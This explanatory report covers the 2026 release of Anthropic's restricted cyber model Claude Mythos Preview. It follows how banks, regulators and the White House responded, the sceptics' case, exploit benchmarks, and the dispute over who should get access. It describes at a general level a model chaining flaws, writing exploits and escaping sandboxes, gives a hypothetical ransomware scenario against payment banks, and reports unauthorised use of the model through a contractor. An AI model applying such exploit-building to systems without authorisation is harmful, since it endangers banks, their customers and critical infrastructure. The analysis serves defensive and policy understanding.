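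Banks also run a lot of old software. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that the model's findings were pushing banks to replace technology near the end of its support, after which the supplier stops issuing patches. If a flaw turns up after that, the bank has to replace the program or build other defences around it.

Even when a patch exists, installing it can be hard for a bank, because that can mean taking a system offline and customers use cards and cash machines around the clock. Banks therefore rank flaws by severity, fix the worst ones quickly and leave the minor ones for a scheduled date. Reuters' sources said Mythos was especially good at chaining several lower-risk flaws into one serious attack. If so, scoring each flaw separately will rank some dangerous ones too low.

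Many banks buy their software from the same suppliers, some of which are slow to install patches. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* explains that an attacker who finds a flaw in one widely used product could use it to get into several banks. Banks also owe each other money throughout the day, and each relies on incoming payments to cover some of its outgoing ones.

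### From a flaw in shared software to a halt in payments

In a hypothetical case, thirty banks use the same program to send payment instructions to the national payment network, and its supplier issues a patch for a flaw. An attacker gives an AI model the old and new versions, and the model works out what changed and writes an exploit overnight. Elderson said that Mythos could do in hours what used to take weeks.

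The banks plan to install the patch at the weekend, because stopping the program on a working day would stop payments. On Wednesday the attacker breaks into three of the banks. The new flaw gives access only to a limited account, but each bank also has an older one that its staff rated as minor and scheduled for repair next quarter. The attacker combines the two, takes control of the payment servers, encrypts them and demands a ransom.

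Bank A, one of the three, was due to send $8 billion that day and receive about the same. It can still receive money but cannot send any. Bank B was expecting $2 billion from Bank A to fund its own payments. It has only $500 million to spare, so it holds back the other $1.5 billion, and the banks waiting for that money start to delay their payments too. Nobody has stolen anything and every bank is still solvent, but money is piling up at Bank A and running short elsewhere.

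Meanwhile, the other 27 banks cannot tell whether the attacker is also inside their systems. The cautious response is to disconnect the program, install the patch and check the servers. If most of them do this at once, the precaution will stop more payments than the attack did. By Thursday, some companies cannot pay wages and some people cannot complete their house purchases.

Several things could stop the chain earlier. The central bank could lend Bank B the missing $1.5 billion, and Bank A could send its most urgent payments through another channel. Separating the payment servers from the rest of the network might also have kept the intruder out of them. So a stoppage of a day or two is much easier to imagine than a financial collapse. The worse outcomes depend on how long Bank A takes to rebuild its servers, because customers who cannot use their money for a week may move it as soon as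 they can.

### Repairs inside the US banks

On May 12, five weeks after the Treasury meeting, Reuters reported that Mythos was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity, citing a source familiar with the findings. Banks were patching some of them within days, when they might once have waited weeks, and two sources said the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often. The larger banks were also sharing their findings with smaller ones.

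No bank spoke about its findings on the record, and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters did not say how many of the minor flaws Mythos had combined into an attack that could have done serious harm. But it also cited a senior bank regulator, who had no product to sell, as saying the model was as powerful as anticipated. Getting results also took preparation. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said his team spent an entire weekend working out how best to use the model before looking for bugs.

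The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then paused some of their cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks' staff could concentrate on patching. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the OCC was itself trying out Mythos. The pause is better evidence of official concern than a speech would be, because the regulators suspended some of their own checks on the banks.

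Dimon said at an Anthropic event in May that JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on the problem full time. He thought the new tools make banks more vulnerable at first and help protect them only later, which is plausible for any organisation with a backlog of repairs. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, he called the banks themselves "rather well-protected" but said that this was not true of everything they rely on. In the invented case above, the attacker also gets in through a supplier's program.

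Ben Harris, who runs the security firm watchTowr, summed up his talks with banks as "hysteria". Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, told journalists in April that Mythos was not causing panic at his bank, though any bank's chief executive has a reason to reassure people. Harris's remark describes the mood among his contacts but doesn't show whether it was justified, and many practitioners doubted that it was.

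### What supervisors elsewhere asked banks to do

Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives at a meeting on April 10, the ministry confirmed to Reuters. The British government published its AI Security Institute's test results in an open letter on April 15. The institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, according to Sims, Azhar and Bautzer in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. British regulators called in the banks around the same time.

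The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the British Treasury on May 15. It warns that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, and at greater speed and lower cost. It asks financial firms to do the following:

- make sure that directors understand the risk well enough to set a strategy, and take it into account in spending decisions, particularly on software that suppliers no longer support;
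- find, rank and repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate;
- keep track of outside software, including open-source components, and be ready to fix flaws that other people report in it;
- limit what an intruder could reach, and consider AI-enabled defences that work at the speed of the attacks;
- be able to recover quickly from disruption.

The statement ends with a note that it is not meant to introduce new expectations. Firms that already followed the rules on operational resilience should have been doing most of this. The authorities thought AI had made the old advice more urgent and warned that firms that had neglected the basics would become steadily more exposed.

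European supervisors became more worried between April and May. In mid-April, three of them told Sims and colleagues that they were not yet overly concerned and were handling Mythos through their usual procedures. By May 13, Elderson was calling Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity". He was impressed by how fast it found flaws, how well it combined minor ones into attacks that used to take teams of experts several days, and how quickly it could turn a patch into an exploit.

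Elderson told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, fix even minor flaws right away, and plan for attacks on other infrastructure they depend on. Euro area banks had no access to Mythos, but he said this was "not an excuse for inaction". He suggested that they could learn something from the priorities of American banks that did have it, since those priorities might reflect what the model had found.

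His advice to fix everything at once also carries a risk, because a rushed patch can cause an outage. The British statement asks firms to speed up while managing the operational risks of doing so, but leaves them to decide how to balance the two.

The ECB then called banks to a meeting on May 26. It also planned to turn to US banks that had the model, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Elderson told the *Financial Times* that the ECB had been raising the same issues with banks for years, and that AI meant they "need to be dealt with faster". The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* reports that Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board, later wrote to chief executives asking for plans by the end of October for faster patching, stronger AI-enabled defences and closer oversight of technology suppliers.

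The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on May 18 and 19. In their communiqué, published by the University of Toronto's research group on the G7 (2026), they said that the group's cyber experts would map the risks and opportunities of AI and, where appropriate, share more information and identify best practices. They asked nothing of banks directly. Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported that the countries would produce specific countermeasures before their June summit, but the communiqué's paragraph on cybersecurity contains no such promise. On May 18, the G7 finished a joint exercise in which financial authorities practised coordinating their response to a major cross-border cyber incident. According to the US Treasury, the G7 also agreed to hold such exercises more often.

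In Asia, South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service met information security officials from financial firms in mid-April to review the risks from Mythos. Japan worked through the G7, and its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, named Mythos as a reason the group agreed to exchange more information (Mondo Visione, *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers*, 2026).

### Which banks had the models

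Sims and colleagues reported that some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan's place among the launch partners gave it an unfair advantage. Several other large US banks also had Mythos. Pick and Solomon confirmed on earnings calls in April that their banks had it, and BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios that his bank had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models (*BNY tests new OpenAI, Anthropic models*, 2026).

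It is less clear which banks had GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's April 16 list of participants in Trusted Access for Cyber included seven US banks and the asset manager BlackRock, but it did not show which of them had the model. Vince's statement is the clearest public confirmation from a bank.

| Bank | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Launch partner | On the April 16 list |
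| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Confirmed by their chief executives | On the April 16 list |
| BNY | Confirmed by its chief executive | On the April 16 list; chief executive confirmed access to a cyber model |
| Bank of America, Citigroup | Reported by unnamed sources | On the April 16 list |
| US Bank | Not among the banks Reuters named | On the April 16 list |

Six of the seven banks on OpenAI's list were also using Mythos or were reported to be. In April, OpenAI's supposedly broader programme mostly gave a second model to large US banks that already had Mythos.

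Reuters reported that many smaller US banks could not afford Mythos, which cost five times as much to use as Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model. Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. Attackers may well prefer a small bank with a small security team. The large banks' warnings to smaller ones helped, but a warning about a flaw in a shared product does not help a small bank find flaws in its own code.

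British banks expected Mythos in April. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's European business, told Bloomberg that they would get it "in the very near term, like in the next week", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos*. They still didn't have it when the governor of the Bank of England later complained about the wait. Anthropic replied that it was working hard to expand access but that Mythos needed more careful handling than GPT-5.5.

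OpenAI filled some of the gap by giving its newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, according to FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks*. NatWest and Santander had access under earlier agreements. Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI had also given access to banks in the EU, Canada and Japan. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos performed similarly in its tests, so a bank with OpenAI's model may have been nearly as well equipped as one with Anthropic's.

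Sewing, whose bank was among those without Mythos in April, said everyone was trying to get it but that he thought it right to limit access for now. A wider release would have helped more banks find their flaws, but also created more opportunities to steal or misuse the model. European supervisors had little say, because a private US company decided which banks could use the model.

### The White House order on new models

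The Trump administration took office dismissive of AI safety rules, but after Mythos its officials argued about how strict such rules should be. Hassett wanted every AI company's new models to undergo a safety review like the one for new drugs, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Some officials wanted mandatory vetting of all new models, while others wanted to require a review only from companies seeking government contracts.

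The draft executive order that reached President Trump in May was milder than any of these. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes a voluntary scheme under which the government could study new models for 90 days before their public release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests, and the Treasury would arrange for AI companies to share information with defenders of critical infrastructure. Security testers in finance and healthcare would also get access to the models.

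According to Lawfare, the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. Fortune (2026) attributed the reversal to last-minute lobbying by Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. Both were already restricting their most capable cyber models, so the scheme would have required less change from them than from some competitors.

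On June 2, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable cyber models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, get security tools and, where appropriate, the models themselves.

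The order's most practical measure for banks was a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It opened in July as Gold Eagle. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to the clearinghouse, presumably because the report would show that the bank had known about the flaws. That could discourage the cooperation the clearinghouse depends on.

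Officials finished the voluntary framework for new models in August but did not publish it. Companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but outsiders could not see which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it applied only to closed models, so it did not address the danger from open-weight ones.

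On October 13, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, although the order said it would not create one. He also asked whether the arrangement prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to supervisors in London and Frankfurt, who spent the spring preparing banks for a model that most of those banks could not use.

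By December the worry extended to the US authorities' own systems. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that leaders of the Federal Reserve, the OCC and two other bank regulators told a House committee they were being "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system.

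## Security practitioners who thought the alarm overblown

In mid-May, while finance ministers and central bankers were still arranging meetings about Claude Mythos, some security practitioners thought the reaction had gone too far. Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers" in Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (May 20, 2026). He called the model "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks.

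The sceptics made different arguments, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some said AI had been finding flaws for a long time. Others said that criminals have easier ways to break in, or that a flaw found in a test is far from a successful attack. Sceptics also accused Anthropic of frightening people to sell its product.

### Whether finding flaws with AI was already routine

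An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, whom Reuters did not name, said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months, if not years. The researcher said the time went into checking which bugs were real, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, took a similar view in *The Guardian*. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), he argued that Mythos was not evidently better than other language models at finding bugs, but that the world still had to deal with that ability.

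Anthropic largely agreed that public models could already find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 had found them "almost everywhere we looked". They had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the model found, and all were real. They advised defenders without Mythos to start using public models immediately, and expected that many would find hundreds of flaws.

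In *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn’t rewrite the rules*, Mohammad Ahmad (2026), who teaches information systems at West Virginia University, also observed that the flaws mostly belong to well-understood types, and that Mythos follows the same steps as a human tester, only much faster. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the danger because, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, most people who break into software also reuse known types of flaw.

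Anthropic claimed that what was new about Mythos Preview was its ability to build exploits. It based this partly on the Firefox test that Krikorian had cited, in which Mythos Preview far outdid Opus 4.6. In that test, Mythos made 181 successful attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found earlier. Ahmad misreads this result, writing that Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox and built exploits for 181 of them.

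Better evidence came in May from a test that Anthropic had not designed. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 since-patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to write an exploit. Software then scores the model's progress on a scale from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

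*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it with the same harness. Another model reached it twice with its own proprietary harness. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but Lee and Brumley's team checked the results and transcripts.

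The researcher who spoke to Reuters was therefore right about finding flaws, but the argument does not extend to exploiting them. The security firms AISLE and Vidoc examined the size of the gap between models in finding flaws by trying some of Anthropic's published cases on other models.

### How break-ins usually happen

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official then at the security firm Halcyon, told Reuters that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI". She said that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and that most threats still did not depend on AI.

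Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec gives the fullest version of this argument in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026). He complains that his industry forgets how companies get hacked whenever something new comes along. In a typical case, a criminal buys a working password or tricks an employee into giving one away, so nobody has to discover a flaw. The criminal logs in, finds that the account can reach far more of the network than it should, steals what looks valuable and encrypts the rest. Elze recommends The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of real break-ins, as a corrective to the headlines. He says the sophisticated work in those cases usually starts after the intruder is inside.

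Figures published that spring support Kaiser and Elze only in part. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that 31% began with someone exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploits were now the most common way in, having overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Credentials were the first step in only 13% of breaches but played a part at some stage in 39%, according to Passwork, which sells password management.

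That does not mean the exploits were new or written by AI. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains. Verizon blamed slow repair. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median repair took 43 days. Many of these flaws are the old, published ones that Elze had in mind.

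Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had found exploits to be the most common way into victims' systems for six years running, with 32% of intrusions in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Google still attributes the "vast majority" of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and says that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. How attackers get in also depends on the target. In the attacks on cloud systems that Mandiant investigated, exploits accounted for only 6% and deception by telephone for 23%, SecurityWeek reported.

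Some of the coverage made the mistake Evans complained about. Devdiscourse's headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, presents a finding about exploits of every kind as one about AI. Verizon had invited the mistake by writing in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that nearly a third of breaches start with exploitation "in an AI world", although it also acknowledged that its data predated the latest models.

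Attackers were using AI, but mostly for familiar work. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with Verizon. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, and skilled ones may be better at avoiding notice. It also ends just before Mythos Preview came out.

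### Whether cheaper exploits would matter

Records of past break-ins date from when exploits were expensive, so they can't show what attackers will choose once exploits are cheap. Elze's own history gives some reason to worry. He recalls criminals renting kits such as Blackhole, which attacked visitors' browsers automatically, for "pocket change". Customers needed a supply of visitors and a way to make money from them, but no skill at writing exploits. Someone else had written the exploits once and sold them many times, which let far more people take part in that kind of crime.

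The researcher who told Reuters that AI bug hunting was not new also conceded that Mythos could find more "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models, which lowered the barrier to entry. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a machine remotely, went home, and had a complete exploit by morning. Those engineers were not typical amateurs, since they worked at an AI company and had access to its computers and a tested harness.

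Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Reuters that an organisation needs plenty of computing power and a rigorous harness to get the most out of the model. He compared a newcomer to someone who has only ridden a bike getting into a Formula One car. Nick Adam of the financial firm State Street agreed that there was a barrier but expected someone to remove it "pretty quickly". Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this class would be widely available in six to 12 months and that building exploits would then need far less expertise.

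Experts may also gain more than Kaiser's remark suggests. One of the ExploitBench flaws already had public exploits, which worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time. Reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one try before someone notices. Lee said that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had considered the same plan as Mythos Preview's but dropped it because it was too complicated.

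Kaiser and Elze make a strong case about where most companies should have spent their money in April 2026, but it is a weaker guide to the following year. Exploits were already the most common way to break in, so making them cheaper would help attackers. A gang would still have no reason to use an exploit where it could buy a working password for very little.

### From a laboratory flaw to a successful intrusion

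Elze also warned against treating every flaw as a way in. Software has always had far more bugs than attackers have used. In his view, the ones that matter are those an attacker can reach in a real attack "at a cost attackers are willing to pay".

The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found shows what he means by reach. The exploit works only if the attacker can send messages to the server's file-sharing service. If the service is open to the internet, anyone can try, and the flaw can be an emergency. It can be a routine repair for the many companies that keep file sharing on an internal network, where the attacker first has to get past email filters, login checks and the monitoring software on employees' computers.

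Anthropic's test results cover only some of the steps between finding a bug and doing harm with it. A proof of concept, Cheng and colleagues explain, shows that someone can trigger a bug, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm. An exploit goes further, but even the top score on ExploitBench amounts to controlling one browser tab. In the Firefox test, Anthropic's researchers left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep an attack on a web page from spreading to the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

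Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere assembled ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws. They gave the model a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and switched off some of the usual defences. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which managed 15. Mythos Preview still failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, in conditions that favoured the attacker.

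Other results are harder for sceptics to dismiss. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four flaws into one browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Ahmad reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it became the first AI model to take over a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. He calls such results real but incomplete.

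Elze himself noted that flaws an outsider can't reach become valuable once an intruder is inside, so his argument about reach doesn't justify dismissing them all. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password usually has an ordinary employee's limited rights and wants an administrator's. One of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits provides those rights, and it took less than a day and cost under $2,000 to produce. Elze expected models of this kind to shorten the path from a first foothold to control of a network.

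### The charge of marketing by fear

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, made the most quoted attack on Anthropic's motives. He accused the company of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a Core Memory podcast episode he recorded with his co-founder Greg Brockman. Reuters made a milder version of the point, writing that Anthropic's framing and its choice of a few firms for Project Glasswing had raised both the perceived threat and the company's stature.

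OpenAI was also restricting its own cyber models, and after Altman's remark it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. A source familiar with that model told Axios it was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who was using such models, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

This does not quite make Altman a hypocrite, because OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only the version that refuses less. He could consistently believe that a capable model with good safeguards is safe to release. But OpenAI accepted that a model that will attack live systems should not go to everyone, which was a large part of Anthropic's case. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as the two companies' shared strategy for "controlling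 their most cyber-capable models while still commercializing them". Restricting access had become part of how both did business, whatever it also did for safety, and those left out complained.

Anthropic's motive, like CrowdStrike's, does not make its warning false. In *Mythos*, the Swedish security firm Truesec rejected the idea that the model was only clever publicity, calling it "neither the apocalypse nor a bluff". The motive is a good reason to discount claims that rest on Anthropic's word alone, such as its estimate of more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the flaws that OpenBSD and FFmpeg confirmed and fixed, or a benchmark that university researchers built and checked.

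Many of the sceptics had commercial interests too. Semgrep makes tools for finding flaws in code, and OpenAI had named it as a partner. TrustedSec and Halcyon earn their money dealing with the ordinary break-ins that Elze and Kaiser wanted people to worry about, and Altman was talking about a rival.

The suspicion continued into September, when AI companies were warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain, and its headline suggested that they also wanted to shape how governments control AI.

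### What the sceptics wanted done

Few of these critics thought Mythos was unimportant. Ahmad found its abilities impressive, and Elze wrote that anyone who denied it was good at finding bugs was "coping". Elze thought it was a mistake either to dismiss the model as another overhyped demonstration or to conclude that defenders had already lost. He argued that attackers had been getting faster at exploiting newly published flaws for years, that defenders were already failing to keep up, and that Mythos "pours gasoline" on this trend.

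His advice was deliberately dull: patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, tighten control of accounts, and divide networks so that one stolen password does not give access to everything. He also wanted money and staff for the maintainers of open-source software, who would receive reports faster than they could deal with them. Carlini and colleagues likewise urged companies to install patches sooner and to turn on automatic updates. Those raising the alarm and their critics largely agreed on what an ordinary company should do right away.

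Anthropic and Elze differed more over how the problem would end. Anthropic called for a "ground-up reimagining" of computer security, starting at once, while Elze expected the industry to adapt as it had before. His example was thieves who broke into retailers' networks and copied card numbers from the memory of the tills. Better monitoring did not stop them, but chip cards made stolen numbers harder to use in shops, and encryption left little worth stealing on the tills.

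The outcome of that precedent is encouraging, but it took years to reach. The victims Elze names include TJ Maxx, whose owner disclosed its breach in 2007, and Home Depot, which disclosed one in 2014. Retailers were thus losing card data to broadly similar thefts for at least seven years, whereas Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos to be widely available within one year.

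## A few chosen partners or thousands of verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their most sensitive models. Anthropic favoured a small group of partners that it picked itself, while OpenAI favoured a much larger group of users who had verified their identities.

### The case for a small group

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that a few organisations write the code that nearly everyone else runs. When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone's operating system, the update protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of Mythos. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its partners' systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", where the attack surface is everything that attackers could try to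 break into. If only fifty organisations can have the model, the makers of the most widely used software are a sensible choice.

But the protection covers only the partners' products. Apple's access to Mythos does not protect a program that an insurance company wrote for itself twenty years ago, or one from a small supplier that Anthropic did not invite.

Anthropic presented the small group as a temporary measure until it had better safeguards, but gave no end date. It planned to test new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview.

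Willison supported the restriction on launch day, even though it shut him out, calling extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected the caution to be warranted this time. He had looked up OpenBSD's fix for the flaw that Mythos Preview found and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He had also noticed that respected maintainers were worried. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them.

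Those bug reports are good evidence that maintainers needed help soon, but weaker evidence for restricting Mythos. They began arriving before Anthropic announced it, and people were presumably writing them with models that anyone could use. Willison himself noted that GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities.

Jonny Scott, who heads cyber advisory work at the British firm Phoenix Software, was more concerned about who would use the models. In SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (2026), he expected GPT-5.4-Cyber to reach a much broader and more varied group than Mythos Preview, and said the two companies had "very different risk tolerances". In June he wrote an opinion piece for TechRadar titled *Why Anthropic’s closed approach may be safer than OpenAI’s* (Scott, 2026). One advantage of a small group, according to SecurityBrief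 UK, is that Anthropic can monitor more closely how its partners test the model and where the results go.

Each new user also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a programme has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* members is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 members, 18% for 200 and 95% for 3,000. If the chance per member is one in a hundred, the chance of at least one leak among 50 members is about 40%.

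What outsiders gain from access to a cyber model matters as much as how often they get it. GPT-5.4-Cyber was mostly a public model that refused less, so OpenAI could accept more leaks than Anthropic could. Some of what Scott took for a difference in risk tolerance was therefore probably a difference between the models.

### The case for thousands of verified users

OpenAI took the opposing view when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and planned to automate the decisions over time. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

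The claim about practicality is hard to dispute, because no company could study every hospital, water utility and software project and decide which ones deserve a powerful model. A company that chooses by hand is likely to start with organisations it already knows. Anthropic's first group fits that pattern, and the company later acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in it.

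Much of the world's software depends on volunteer maintainers, but they are the hardest people to reach with a list of partners because few outsiders know their names. OpenAI's separate program for them, Codex for Open Source, had given free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects by mid-April. Small companies are also hard to reach this way. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, expected them to suffer disproportionately from AI-driven attacks because they might be unable to keep up. The security entrepreneur Pavel Gurvich said restricted access creates a division between "haves and have-nots".

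However, access to a programme helps only those who can use the model. A rural clinic with one IT technician will get little out of GPT-5.4-Cyber, even if joining is easy. It would gain more if the company that makes its patient-records system used Mythos to find and fix flaws in the software. Wide access most helps skilled people who don't work for a well-known organisation, such as independent researchers, staff at small consultancies and open-source maintainers. Many of them find flaws for a living, and a programme of fifty large organisations leaves most of them out.

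TAC also falls short of OpenAI's principle. OpenAI still decides centrally who gets access, because it writes the criteria, judges who counts as a defender and reserves its most permissive models for the top tiers. The main difference is that any defender could apply to OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had chosen its first partners itself, though this may matter little to applicants OpenAI turns down.

Limiting access to a small group also makes a company's claims harder to check. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy of the BBC, who wrote that "we still do not know enough" about Mythos to tell whether the hopes and fears were justified. Willison could confirm the OpenBSD fix from public code, but neither he nor anyone else outside the programme could examine the thousands of flaws Anthropic had not disclosed or count how often the model had failed.

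That complaint was weaker by the end of May, after the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and the ExploitBench results had appeared. OpenAI had also asked the government bodies evaluating GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine its safeguards as well as its capabilities. But in each case the testers needed the company's cooperation. Researchers who suspect a company of exaggerating need access that it cannot deny them because of that suspicion, and neither programme guaranteed this.

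SecurityBrief UK reported that the choice reminded some observers of an older argument about how to handle newly found software flaws. Some researchers tell only the software's maker and wait for a patch, which keeps the details from attackers. Others favour publishing quickly, so that users can take precautions and the maker is under pressure to act. The case for secrecy is weaker for models than for flaws, because secrecy about a flaw can end once the patch is out, while a model keeps finding new flaws and there is no obvious point at which it becomes safe to share.

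### The unauthorised access to Mythos

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They had got in through the environment of an outside company that worked for Anthropic. The parts of the story do not all have the same backing:

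| Claim | Who stands behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment | Anthropic, on the record |
| Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems | Anthropic, on the record |
| The group had used the model regularly since April 7 | An unnamed person, with documents that Bloomberg viewed |
| The group had not used it for cybersecurity | The unnamed person |

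Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but it cannot show what the group did with the model in the previous two weeks. Anthropic was still investigating when it gave the assurance about its core systems reported in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

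IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), written for security managers, noted that the intruders had used ordinary, well-known techniques, and called the case a reminder of how much risk suppliers and contractors bring. Cristina Criddle wrote in the *Financial Times* that the episode "raises concerns" about whether Anthropic could keep its technology from bad actors.

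Lindner was not surprised. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he estimated that thousands of people worked with the model across the partner companies. "The more they add to this elite group," he said, the more likely the model was to reach someone who should not have it. His estimate corrects the idea that the model had only fifty users. Anthropic presumably lets a partner the size of Microsoft decide which of its employees use the model.

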